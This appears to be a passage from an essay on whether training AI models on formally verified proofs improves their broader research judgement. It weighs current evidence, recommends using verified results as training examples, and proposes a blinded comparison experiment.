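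Even in mathematics, it's hard to know how much proof checkers contribute to a model's success. The OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad wrote its proofs in ordinary language without using Lean. In open-ended work, Kirgis and colleagues' agents were much better at running experiments than at drawing conclusions from them. This is consistent with the idea that skill at checkable tasks doesn't guarantee good judgement, but the study didn't compare models trained in different ways, so it doesn't establish what caused the weakness.

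On present evidence, verified results can replace unflagged ones for training a system to prove theorems in subjects that a formal library covers. To train a system for broader research, a developer should use verified results as the examples of correct work instead of assuming that unflagged papers are correct. The developer can still keep the unflagged papers as unlabeled examples, use random audits to estimate how many are wrong, and pay experts to judge importance and clarity.

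Researchers could test transfer directly by giving two copies of the same model extra training, one with rewards from a proof checker and the other on ordinary research papers, using the same amount of computing power for each. Both copies would then carry out projects in fields such as economics and biology, and experts would grade the projects without knowing which copy had done each one. The experts would need to score the conclusions separately from the code, because proof training could easily improve only the code.
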